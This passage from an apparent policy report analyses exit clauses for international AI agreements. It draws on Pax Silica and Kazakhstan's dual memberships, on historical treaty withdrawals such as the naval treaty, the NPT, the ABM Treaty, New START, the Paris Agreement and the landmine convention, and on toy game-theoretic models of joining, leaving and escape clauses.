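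Partly reversing an exit recovers little of what was lost. The UK and the EU concluded a "reset" deal in November 2026 that could add 0.5% to British GDP (Herbert, 2026, *Brexit reset deal could give 0.5% GDP boost to UK*).

The percentages do not carry over to AI. EU rules reach most of a member's economy, and the UK had been integrating for four decades. No AI agreement comes close to that. But a chip-producing bloc could cut a departing member off from an essential supply, which the EU never did to the UK. The estimates also cover only economic losses. Many Brexit voters wanted national control over laws and immigration, which is part of the value of being outside but does not show up in GDP.

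### Pax Silica and the pressure to choose sides

The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals, in December 2025. *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, lists the first signatories of the coalition's declaration as the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories, including the European Union.

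Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* points out that the declaration is a non-binding statement of intent and introduces no new chip policies. Any member can therefore leave at any time, and the only question is what it would lose. Members get access to shared investment projects. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, listed a few in an interview in Prokerala's *AI security* (2026), including $50 million for an AI logistics platform in Panama and a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University. Most countries could do without benefits this small, and would worry more about whether American officials would treat their next application for chips less favorably.

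Kazakhstan joined the Pax Silica Initiative on 25 June 2026, the first country in its region to do so, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later it signed the founding agreement of the Beijing-backed World AI Cooperation Organization. No other country was known to have joined both.

On 14 August Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter telling partners that they could not combine membership of Pax Silica with membership of initiatives whose expectations conflicted with it. The draft was addressed to the 35 countries that had signed a separate American statement on AI opportunity, some of which were not in Pax Silica. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote. The draft did not name China, and Reuters could not find out when the department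 would send it or whether the wording would change.

The warning has had little visible effect so far. IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) reported that Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan were dismissing the idea by late August. Uzbekistan has joined only the Chinese-led organisation but wants more cooperation with Washington. In late October RUSI still counted Kazakhstan as a member of both groups. On 9 November the *Astana Times* ran an opinion article by Kemelova (2026), *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, whose headline implies that both partnerships are current.

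A week later the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. The other nine were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did most Pax Silica members, including the European Union, so its absence doesn't prove that it was being punished. The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

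The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily nevertheless attacked it as an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). The description is partisan, but the valuable projects could move to a smaller group. The countries left out would then still be members of Pax Silica but would have less reason to stay.

### Whether joining both groups preserves the exit

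A country in two rival groups can fall back on one if it falls out with the other, but only if each group can supply what the country would lose. Suppose each group's supplier has a 10% chance of cutting the country off over a decade, independently of the other. If either supplier can do the other's job, the country loses its service only when both cut it off, a 1% chance. If it needs American chips and Chinese network equipment to run the same service, losing either is enough, and the chance rises to 19%.

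Kazakhstan looks closer to the second case. According to RUSI, the United States supplies its chips, the foundations of its models and eventually some of its cloud computing, while China supplies parts of several layers of the AI stack. China might struggle to replace the American chips because, according to The Times of Central Asia, it is still trying to reduce its own technology sector's dependence on American components. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Multi-Vector Policy in Central Asia*, published by the Turkish think tank ANKASAM, finds that the region's diplomatic balancing has not yet led to matching diversification in practice, and that China still dominates the region's digital infrastructure.

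The two risks aren't independent either. The State Department's draft would have made membership of one group a reason for exclusion from the other. If Washington enforced such a rule, joining a second group as insurance against a break would make that break happen sooner.

Double membership has nonetheless kept Kazakhstan's options open so far, perhaps because the United States wants its minerals. A country with nothing comparable to offer should be cautious about copying this approach. It could test its position by listing its important AI systems and checking whether each would still run if either group cut off supplies.

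### Open-weight models as an outside option

Open-weight models can give a country without a frontier laboratory some independence. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, and nobody can take the copy back. Kazakhstan's two main Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, use weights published by the American company Meta, and they would keep working if Kazakhstan left Pax Silica.

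A state leaving an American-led group may not be able to count on future versions of Chinese open-weight models, which have improved quickly. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Beijing was considering restrictions on foreign access to some of China's leading models. If it imposed them, foreign users would keep the copies they had, but those copies would fall further behind each year. Users would also still need chips to run them.

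Even replacing a model can be slow. A company that only sends questions to a model can probably switch to another within days. Switching takes far longer if the company has retrained the model on its own data and built dozens of products around its particular behavior, because engineers have to redo and retest that work. Companies can come to depend on a foreign model in this way even if their government has no agreement with the country that produced it, so a government that checked only its treaties would miss this dependence.

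### States that make AI and states that rent it

No state makes everything it needs for AI. The United States has leading laboratories and chip designers, but Pax Silica is partly meant to reduce the country's reliance on adversaries for minerals and other supplies. China has strong laboratories and dominates several critical minerals, but still uses American components. Either would be harmed by leaving an agreement that secured its supplies, though it could meanwhile keep training new models with the chips and engineers it already had.

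A state that rents everything could lose its computing power and its models within weeks. Kazakhstan is better off because it has supercomputers at home and downloaded models to run on them. If it left and lost its foreign suppliers, it would still have roughly the AI it had on the day it left. At the current pace of progress, that AI would within a year or two be a poor substitute for what foreign suppliers offered, though it might be enough if AI stopped improving.

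A member that rents its computing power may also have less to gain from leaving. Under a treaty that capped the size of training runs, a country with no large data centres gives up little by complying, because it could not have exceeded the cap. It is more likely to object to its share of the chips or its lack of votes, and leaving would give it neither. A state with its own laboratories gives up larger training runs by complying, and could start them as soon as it left.

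An exit clause that treats all members alike therefore gives them very unequal freedom to leave. The states that can most easily leave are also those whose departure would most damage an agreement on dangerous AI. A longer notice period for everyone would delay their exit, but it would also delay the renters, who are already the least able to leave.

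## Using the record of past withdrawals

Governments have been leaving treaties and international organisations for more than a century, and researchers have counted the departures. Drafters can use these counts to make a first estimate of how likely an AI agreement is to lose members and which members are likely to leave. Individual cases are a better guide to how particular exit terms work under strain.

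### How often members leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counted only 572 between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications, or one for every 130. Part of the gap arises because Schmidt counted only cases in which one state left while the others remained bound, which excludes cases in which states ended an agreement together.

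A forecast needs a rate over time. Helfer divided the withdrawals in each five-year period by all the ratifications up to the end of that period. In ten of the twelve periods the result was between 0.5% and 1.3%. Take 1% as a round figure, and suppose that 30 states join an AI treaty. Over ten years, which is two such periods, one would expect:

*30 members × 1% × 2 = 0.6 withdrawals*

Most treaties lose no members, and a few lose many. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties that states concluded after 1945, only 191 (3.5%) had lost any member by the end of 2004. The share was 14% among treaties from the late 1940s, which were by then more than half a century old. If withdrawals were spread evenly across treaties, the chance of losing at least one member would be about 45%, but because they are concentrated in a few treaties, that figure is far too high for a typical one.

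Withdrawals from international organisations are bunched in the same way. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, the political scientists von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) found 387 withdrawals from formal international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, with no recent increase. All of them were from 90 of the 534 organisations in the data, according to their explainer for Good Authority, *Exiting an international organization*. The data cover only organisations with a founding treaty, at least three member states and a secretariat.

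*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024), an earlier statistical study, gives a rate that is easier to use. On average, an organisation had a 1.4% chance each year that at least one member would announce its departure. That comes to about 13% over ten years, and somewhat less for an organisation picked at random, because some organisations lose members repeatedly.

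A reasonable starting estimate is therefore that a new AI agreement has about a one in ten chance, or a little less, of losing a member in its first decade. If it loses one, it could well lose several. This estimate fits the World AI Cooperation Organization fairly well, since it has a founding treaty and mostly technical aims, but it fits Pax Silica badly, because neither kind of count includes non-binding declarations.

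The estimate is much too low for a treaty that would stop major powers from building something they want. Since 2001 the United States has left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty. Russia has also left Open Skies and a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. There are only a few such cases, but a treaty to halt large training runs has more in common with these treaties than with the average organisation.

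### Which members leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the two main predictors of a state leaving an organisation are a shift in its policy preferences away from those of the other members and a decline in its power. A declining state will have less bargaining power later, so it has more reason than a rising state to try a drastic tactic now. About two-thirds of withdrawals were attempts to negotiate some change.

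Populist and nationalist governments complain more about international organisations but have not left them at a higher rate. The two researchers found that organisations with more authority don't lose more members either, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants an AI agreement with inspectors. They acknowledge that Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found more withdrawals from such organisations.

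The finding about declining power may not carry over to AI. A government whose laboratories were close to a decisive advance would be gaining power and would benefit most from dropping the limits. The organisations in the data rarely kept a member from a comparable advantage.

By one estimate, states carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave organisations. But they usually follow through once they formally announce a withdrawal. They announced just over 400 between 1913 and 2022, and 387 took place. A drafter or diplomat can therefore treat a president's angry speech as perhaps a one-in-ten chance of departure, but assume that a member that has filed formal notice will probably leave.

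### What leaving costs, and who follows

Leaving an international organisation harms a state's reputation more than its income. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, a summary of their book chapter, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) report that countries that left organisations later received worse political risk ratings and were less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Leaving economic organisations caused only limited material losses on average, partly because states tend to leave where they can find a substitute.

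These penalties would do little to deter the states that matter most to an AI agreement. The United States and China have permanent seats on the Security Council, so they do not need to be elected to it. The drop in new agreements that Schmidt measured is more relevant to them. It came from the departing state's fellow members, while non-members did not react in the same way. The drop was larger when the withdrawal drew more public attention, and after withdrawals from security and economic treaties it extended to agreements on other subjects. A major power that left a large, well-known AI treaty would probably face a larger drop than average.

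Most withdrawals from organisations are isolated, but the departure of a powerful state makes others more likely. After the United Kingdom left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states left by 2017, among them France, Belgium and New Zealand. In Schmidt's data, 222 of the 572 exits were the first from their treaty, and the rest came from treaties that another state had already left. The later exits weren't necessarily imitation, since several members may have disliked the same thing, as when some whaling members left the whaling commission after it agreed in 1982 to halt commercial whaling.

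About 40% to 50% of states that leave an organisation eventually rejoin. The United States has left UNESCO twice and returned twice, and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026.

The 2024 study also found that departures do not, on average, kill organisations, 136 of which died during the period it covered. The departure of a founding member raised the risk of death in the following year roughly fivefold, whereas the departure of an economically powerful member seemed to help an organisation survive. The second result is weaker than it looks because organisations die in only 0.7% of the years in the data. After 100 departures by powerful states, one would expect fewer than one death in the following year even if they had no effect. The study found mostly similar results over longer periods.

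Survival is also a low standard, since an organisation counts as surviving if it keeps three members and a secretariat and holds a full meeting once every ten years. An AI body could meet that standard for decades after the United States or China had left, without restraining anyone's AI development.

The remaining members sometimes achieve more after a state withdraws. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the US withdrawal from the World Health Organization may have made it easier for the others to agree on a pandemic treaty. In later work on treaties, Schmidt found that a withdrawal speeds up reform of the treaty the state left, but slows reform elsewhere by damaging relations.

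### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a 16-inch calibre. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers the treaty relevant to AI because it put numerical limits on technology that nobody had yet built, much as a compute cap would.

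The treaty bound its members until at least the end of 1936. Any member could end it for all of them, on that date or later, by giving two years' notice. Japan, which wanted a fleet as large as the American and British ones, gave notice on 29 December 1934, just in time for the treaty to end on the earliest possible date.

By then, Japanese designers were already working on the battleship that became *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the permitted size and carried 18-inch guns. The shipyard started building it in November 1937. The notice period had delayed construction but not design. In an AI agreement, a departing state could likewise spend its notice period choosing sites, ordering power equipment and testing algorithms on permitted machines, then start a large training run on the first day it was no longer bound.

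Finke considers the naval treaty a relative success, and partly for that reason would omit a withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if no state outside it could build frontier AI. But the treaty allowed its members to withdraw, and it lasted exactly as long as its text required, so it is better evidence for a fixed first term than for a ban on leaving.

### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

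Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has been of indefinite duration since 1995, requires three months' notice of withdrawal (Finke incorrectly gives six). North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993, after international inspectors asked to see two suspected nuclear sites. On 11 June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it suspended the notice after talks with the United States. Under a deal the following year, North Korea was to receive fuel oil and two nuclear reactors.

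The deal collapsed in 2002. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, on the grounds that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. Many governments rejected this argument. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice, but neither it nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for pausing one. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, and the treaty's members have never settled whether it is still one of them.

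A researcher could therefore count North Korea as having left once or not at all. The 1993 notice also counts as a threat that worked for a time, because it won concessions without a departure. Members of an AI agreement would have reason to fear a repeat, because a state that can suspend its withdrawal notice on the last day keeps most of the bargaining power of leaving and can later claim that it needs to give only one more day's notice.

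### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, so that neither side could hope to strike first and then block the retaliation. Either country could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001, and its withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks".

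At first the American withdrawal seemed to do little harm. In May 2002, before the withdrawal took effect, Bush and Vladimir Putin signed a new treaty reducing their deployed warheads. The day after the American exit, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, an earlier arms-reduction treaty, but START II had never entered into force. The more serious response came in March 2018, when Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons built to get past missile defences and described them as an answer to the American withdrawal.

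As with Brexit, an early estimate of the damage from the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would probably have been too low. Russia might have built some of its new weapons anyway, so it is hard to say how much of its later build-up the withdrawal caused. But counts of what follows a withdrawal can also miss late effects, since Schmidt's window is seven years and Putin's speech came almost sixteen years after the US left.

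### New START

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, came into force in February 2011 for ten years. The treaty allowed an extension of up to five years, which the two countries agreed to in 2021. Either country could withdraw on three months' notice.

Russia did not use that clause. In February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, although the treaty had no provision for suspension. Washington called the step legally invalid. Russia refused inspections and stopped sharing data on its forces, but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States later withheld some of its own data in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

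Neither country ever withdrew from New START, so a list of withdrawals would count it as a treaty that nobody left. But for its last three years, the treaty amounted to two promises that neither side could check by inspection. Satellites and other intelligence still gave each side a rough idea of the other's missiles. Training runs are harder to see from above than missile silos, so an AI treaty that lost its inspectors in this way might be worth much less.

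### The Paris Agreement

The United States has left the Paris Agreement on climate change twice under the same clause. A state must have been a party for three years before it can give notice, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. President Trump announced the first exit in June 2017, but the government could not file the notice until 4 November 2019. The country left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election Trump lost to Joe Biden. Biden moved to rejoin when he took office, and the country was out for 107 days.

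*Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) concludes that the exit clause "essentially muted the real impact" of the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. That was true in 2020, but the three-year bar on giving notice had expired by the time Trump returned to office in January 2025. The UN received the second notice on 27 January 2025, and the United States left exactly a year later, with almost three years of Trump's term left.

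The clause delayed one departure until the next president could undo it, and the other by only a year. A long first term can protect an AI agreement from the government in power when the agreement starts, but not from a hostile government elected later. No other country has left the Paris Agreement. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?*, expects no others to leave, because public support for such agreements held up in other countries when the United States disengaged.

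### The landmine convention

The convention banning anti-personnel landmines came into force in 1999, and no state gave notice of withdrawal until 27 June 2025, when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did. Finland followed in July and Poland in August. The convention requires six months' notice, so the Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

All five countries border Russia, which never joined the convention and has used mines heavily in Ukraine. In March 2025, the Baltic and Polish defence ministers jointly recommended leaving. The withdrawals look like a shared response to one threat, with each departure making the next easier to justify. The great majority of the convention's more than 160 members stayed.

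Under the convention, a state that is at war when its notice expires remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine was already at war, so giving notice would not have freed it during the fighting. In July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the convention instead, and several members objected that the text does not allow this. The five others left while they were at peace. The rule was meant to keep members bound in an emergency, but it may have given them a reason to leave before one began.

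This is probably the closest parallel to a future AI treaty with important states outside it. The departing members still believed that mines harm civilians, but they thought the ban had become too dangerous to keep next to a neighbour that ignored it. If a non-member came close to building superintelligence, the members with most to fear from it might reason the same way, and several could leave within weeks of one another.

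### The American withdrawals of 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies. Of these, 35 were outside the United Nations and 31 were UN entities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). Until then the country had left 18 formal organisations, never more than two in a year. Good Authority counts only six of the 66 as formal organisations. The rest are mostly forums, funds, coalitions and parts of the UN. A few, such as the UN University, have no member states, so there was no membership to give up.

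None of the 66 appears to exist mainly to govern AI. The closest is the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of more than 40 governments that promotes human rights on the internet. The United States helped build it and chaired it in 2023. According to Lawfare, it has recently worked on guidelines for global AI governance. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* identifies two other bodies on the list that deal with cybersecurity, the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and a European centre for countering hybrid threats.

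The main technical bodies are not on the list of 66 organisations the United States is leaving. Digital Watch's *US exit from global bodies leaves digital governance mostly intact* reports that the United States still supports the International Telecommunication Union and the international standards organisations, and attributes this to the influence it gets from them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see the same pattern across the 66 withdrawals, since the United States is staying in the United Nations itself and the World Bank, where it has most power. An AI organisation might therefore keep a major power as a member by giving it a large say, but smaller members would lose some of their own influence.

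The list includes the UN's framework convention on climate change (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*, 2026). Only parties to that convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. After leaving it, a future president would have to rejoin two treaties instead of one, so this exit could be harder to reverse than the first.

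### Why the record may mislead

States tend to join treaties they expect to keep, so a low rate of withdrawal may only show that most treaties require little of their members. More states might leave an AI treaty that required real sacrifices than the average rate suggests. Helfer's count also omits treaties that forbid withdrawal or have no exit clause, so it cannot show how often states would leave a treaty when they had no legal right to do so.

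A treaty can keep all its members and still fail. No state has withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has 189 parties and no inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme while it was a party, as Russian president Boris Yeltsin later admitted. A low rate of withdrawal from an AI treaty without inspections would likewise be poor evidence that members were complying.

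When a state gets what it wants by threatening to leave an agreement, it stays, and there is no withdrawal to count. This happened with the American notice under the Warsaw Convention and again with the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for international mail. The United States gave notice in 2018 that it would leave the Union, then cancelled the notice after winning changes to the charges it paid, especially on post from China. Helfer warns that, for this reason, counts of withdrawals greatly understate how much states use the possibility of leaving.

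The cases here are also biased towards withdrawal, since most of them are famous because somebody left. Other treaties have lost no members, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which almost every country has joined. The Protocol limited a dangerous technology at some cost to industry, but companies soon found substitutes for the chemicals, while frontier AI has no obvious substitute.

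None of these treaties covered a technology that moved as fast as AI. Helfer found that older treaties were more likely to have lost members, and suggested that treaties may have a shelf life. No country left the landmine convention for its first 26 years, and the naval treaty lasted until its 14-year minimum ran out. Finke estimates that China's best models are about seven months behind America's, and reports that a developer has built a frontier data centre in around four months. If an AI treaty had the two-year notice period of the 1922 naval treaty, a government could announce its withdrawal, build a data centre and see the lead in AI change hands before it could legally use the data centre.

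## Deciding how hard leaving should be

Drafters can't use the record of withdrawals to decide how strict an exit clause should be, because states knew how they could leave when they chose which treaties to join. If few states left a treaty with a strict clause, the clause may have kept members in, or it may have kept doubtful states from joining. Easier exit attracts more members but weakens their promises to one another.

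Leaving an agreement can be hard because the text forbids it for some years or requires long notice, or because the member would lose something valuable. Two toy examples with invented numbers show how this affects a state's decision to join and its later decision to stay.

### Toy example: whether to join

A state thinks an AI agreement has a 70% chance of turning out well, which would be worth 6 to it compared with staying outside. There is a 30% chance that it turns out badly, perhaps because the rules cripple the state's AI industry and do little for safety. That would cost the state 20. If it could never leave, the expected value of joining would be:

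*0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 20 = −1.8*

The state would stay out. Suppose instead that it could leave once things had gone wrong, having lost only 4:

*0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = +3.0*

With the exit right, the state now joins. The right is worth 3.0 to the state, which would otherwise have stayed out and got nothing. The state will probably never use it.

Leaving doesn't have to be easy for an exit right to have this effect. The state would still join if it lost up to 14 in total by leaving a failed agreement. Without an exit right, only states that put the chance of failure below 23% would join, and the agreement may most need the states that are more doubtful.

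An easy exit also has a drawback for the state that asks for it, because the other members get it too. Suppose they invest less in an agreement that anyone can drop, so that a good outcome is worth only 3. The expected value of joining then falls from 3.0 to 0.9. Under a stricter clause that let the loss reach 10 but kept the good outcome at 6, joining would be worth 1.2, so the state would prefer the stricter clause out of self-interest alone.

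States do ask for exit rights as a condition of joining. Huysmans (2018) argues that governments worried about unwelcome policy changes after joining may demand an exit right as a safeguard. Before the European Union's 2004 enlargement, the incoming members campaigned for what became Article 50, with British and Danish support, according to later work by Huysmans cited in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020). There is also a democratic argument for exit rights, since a treaty nobody can leave binds voters who never chose it. *Treaty Rigidity and Domestic Democracy* even interprets democratic constitutions as requiring governments to include denunciation clauses in their treaties.

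The calculation assumes that the state can list the possible outcomes and will notice a bad one in time, but neither is certain with AI. *Stable Agreements*, which deals with agreements made before advanced AI to shape the world after it, distinguishes between not knowing which future will arrive and not knowing what the possible futures are. A state that doesn't know the possible futures can't fill in the numbers. And if the bad outcome is that an outsider suddenly builds superintelligence, the state may lose the full 20 before it can give notice that it is leaving.

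### Toy example: whether to stay

Once an agreement is in force, a member may want to leave even though nothing has gone wrong, simply to get ahead. Suppose cooperation pays each member *c* a year and an unrestrained race would pay *p*, which is less. The first member to leave gets *g* a year, which is more than *c*, until its rivals respond after *L* years. From then on everyone races. If the member discounts the future at a rate of *r* a year, leaving pays when:

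*g(1 − e^(−rL)) + p·e^(−rL) > c*

The left side is a weighted average of the payoffs from the profitable lead and from the race that follows. The weight on the race, *e^(−rL)*, is smaller when rivals are slow to respond or when the government cares little about later years.

Take *c* = 10, *p* = 4 and *g* = 30. Rearranging the formula gives the longest response time at which the member still prefers to stay:

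*L = ln((g − p) / (g − c)) / r = ln(1.3) / r*

The limit is about 2.6 years at a discount rate of 0.1 and about 6.3 months at 0.5. A government with the lower rate values a benefit one year away at about 90% of the same benefit today, and one with the higher rate values it at about 61%. A government could have the higher rate without being reckless, for example because it is close to an election or expects the agreement to collapse soon whatever it does.

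The limit also depends heavily on the payoffs:

| Payoffs | Limit at r = 0.1 | Limit at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.6 years | 6.3 months |
| Being ahead pays twice as much (g = 60) | 1.1 years | 2.7 months |
| A race is nearly as good as cooperation (p = 8) | 11 months | 2.3 months |
| A race is worth nothing (p = 0) | 4.1 years | 9.7 months |

Suppose the impatient government's rivals would need twelve months to respond. The left side of the inequality is then 14.2, which is above 10, so the government leaves. If the agreement also requires six months' notice, and the government obeys the rules during those months while its rivals start preparing on the day of the notice, it will be ahead for only six months after it leaves. The left side falls to 9.8, so the government stays.

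That margin is thin, and it depends on both sides behaving as described. Notice doesn't help if the departing government secretly starts early, and it helps little if rivals wait to see whether that government will really leave. The departing state can also use the notice period to prepare, as Japan did before the naval treaty ended, so six months of notice may give the others less than six months of safety.

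Members can also make the agreement more stable by shortening their own response time. Finke reports that a frontier data centre was built in about four months. This suggests that a rival that already had chips and power could respond within even the impatient government's limit, though one that first had to find chips probably could not.

The example holds the payoffs fixed, although exit terms would affect who joins and how much members invest. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad 2020) models climate treaties more fully, with participation, technology, enforcement and contract terms all depending on one another. The Kyoto and Paris agreements differ in much of their design but share a five-year commitment period, and the model's predictions are consistent with both facts. No comparable model seems to exist for leaving an AI agreement.

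### If a short lead becomes permanent

In the second example, the rivals always catch up. Suppose instead that whoever leaves first has some chance, during its lead, of gaining a permanent advantage worth 30 a year. A 10% chance lowers the impatient government's limit from 6.3 months to 3.8, and a 20% chance lowers it to about four weeks. Above 23%, leaving is worthwhile however soon the rivals respond, because even the years after their response are worth more than 10 on average.

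Patience doesn't help beyond that point either, since a patient government values a permanent prize at least as much as an impatient one does. The members could keep such an agreement together only by preventing the lead itself, for example by inspecting data centres closely enough that nobody could start a large run before the others were ready. (A permanent advantage for one state would also be a route to lock-in.)

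Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model a race that somebody wins for good. Their report is about AI chips with an added processor that could prove what the chip had done or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Two rival powers each get 1 from cooperating. Winning the race is worth *U*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *w* is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins if it doesn't, breaking it pays when:

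*U × (1 − d) × w > 1*

With *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, a power would need at least a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think inspections could detect a violation early enough that a power would be unlikely to have that good a chance. They acknowledge that this threshold depends heavily on the value of winning. If victory were worth twice as much as cooperation, a 56% chance would be enough.

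They also say that cooperation is safe, whatever the odds of winning, once the risk of catastrophe reaches 1/*U*. This appears to be a slip, because their inequality gives 1 − 1/*U*. The two formulas agree when *U* is 2, but if the prize is worth ten times as much as cooperation, 1/*U* gives a 10% risk and 1 − 1/*U* gives 90%. Fear of catastrophe will therefore not keep governments in an agreement if they think the prize is enormous. As Aarne and Petrie note, the model may also make racing look too unattractive, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than destruction.

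The model concerns secret violations. A power that withdraws openly gives up surprise. If the two powers started level, its chance of winning would therefore be nearer to 50%, and with the original numbers leaving would be worth only 0.68. A government set on winning would rather cheat than withdraw openly. Making lawful exit harder would not stop it from cheating, and spending money on detection would do more.

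The same formula applies to the decision to join. A leading power with an 80% chance of winning would get 1.08 from racing, so it would refuse an equal agreement. The weaker side could persuade it to join by offering concessions worth slightly more than 0.08. If the leader thought the risk of catastrophe was 20% instead of 10%, racing would be worth 0.96 and it would join without concessions.

### Whether the others would really respond

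A member risks less by leaving if the others would carry on without it. This is the central problem in the theory of self-enforcing environmental agreements, which no outside authority can enforce. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models and found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

A small example, much simpler than Barrett's models, shows why. Each of ten countries can restrain itself, which loses that country 10 but gives all ten a benefit of 3 each. If all ten take part, each gains 30 − 10 = 20. If one leaves, it loses nothing and still gains 27 from the other nine's restraint. The nine now gain 17 each, which is less than 20 but much more than the 0 they would get if they all gave up, so they continue. Another country then has the same reason to leave.

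Members stop leaving when four remain, each gaining 2. If one of the four left, each of the other three would give up 10 by restraining itself and get back only 9, so they would stop. The one that left would then gain nothing, so all four stay. The agreement holds at this size because it is too weak to survive another departure.

The ten countries could try to prevent this by threatening to end the agreement if any of them left. But once one had left, the other nine would have to give up 17 each to punish it, so they would be tempted to forgive it. For this reason, one of Barrett's models allows only punishments that members would not want to renegotiate afterwards.

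The number of countries that can sustain an agreement depends on the problem. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett 1998) concludes that three countries are too many for some problems, while even 200 is a small number for others. In a treaty to halt large training runs, neither the United States nor China could leave without expecting a response, but the other members would tolerate the departure of a state with no frontier laboratory.

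An agreement between a few leading AI powers may therefore have less need for a strict exit clause than a climate treaty does, as long as a short lead cannot become permanent. If it could, the other parties would be just as certain to respond to a withdrawal, but they might respond too late.

### A costly way out for bad years

Some governments want to break a rule for a while without leaving the agreement. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) ask how large the penalty for using such an escape clause should be. In their model, two governments have agreed to keep trade barriers low. In each period, unpredictable pressure from domestic firms makes raising barriers more or less tempting. A government can keep the rules, break them, or break them for one period, openly accept a penalty, and then return to cooperation.

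Suppose a government would lose 10 if it left the agreement for good. Breaking the rules is worth 3 to it in an ordinary year, 8 in a bad year and 20 in a crisis. With an escape penalty of 5, the government obeys in ordinary years and accepts the penalty in bad years and crises. With a penalty of 1, it escapes every year, so the agreement has no effect on its behavior. With a penalty of 12, it obeys in ordinary and bad years, but in a crisis it quits for good because the penalty is greater than the loss from leaving.

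Rosendorff and Milner conclude that governments will agree on a moderate penalty, low enough for the agreement to survive a crisis and high enough for it to produce real cooperation between crises. A government accepts the penalty to prove that it intends to return to the agreement, so no outside authority has to enforce it. The institution only has to check that the government has complied. Under the old world trade rules, for example, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate the exporters it harmed or accept equivalent barriers against its own goods.

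An escape clause may also make the agreement easier to reach. The political scientist James Fearon has argued that states bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time, which delays agreement. If a government can occasionally escape a term by accepting a penalty, the exact wording matters less to it. Rosendorff and Milner offer only suggestive evidence for their theory. For example, the heaviest users of trade escape clauses have been democracies, where sudden domestic pressure is most likely to make leaders lose their jobs.

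The model depends on breaches being temporary. A government can lower a tariff again after three years, but it can't erase a laboratory's knowledge of how to train a dangerous system. In an AI agreement, escape clauses would suit rules on things like reporting deadlines or the licensing of ordinary products. But a single use of an escape clause to exceed a cap on the largest training runs could defeat the treaty's purpose.

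A moderate charge could also work for permanent exit. In the second toy example, with a twelve-month response time and no notice period, the impatient government gains about 8.5 in total by leaving, so a one-off exit charge above 8.5 would keep it in. In the first example, the state would already have lost 4 by the time it left, and it would still join if the exit charge added up to 10 more. If the two sets of numbers are comparable, a charge of 9 would keep the impatient government in without deterring the state in the first example from joining.

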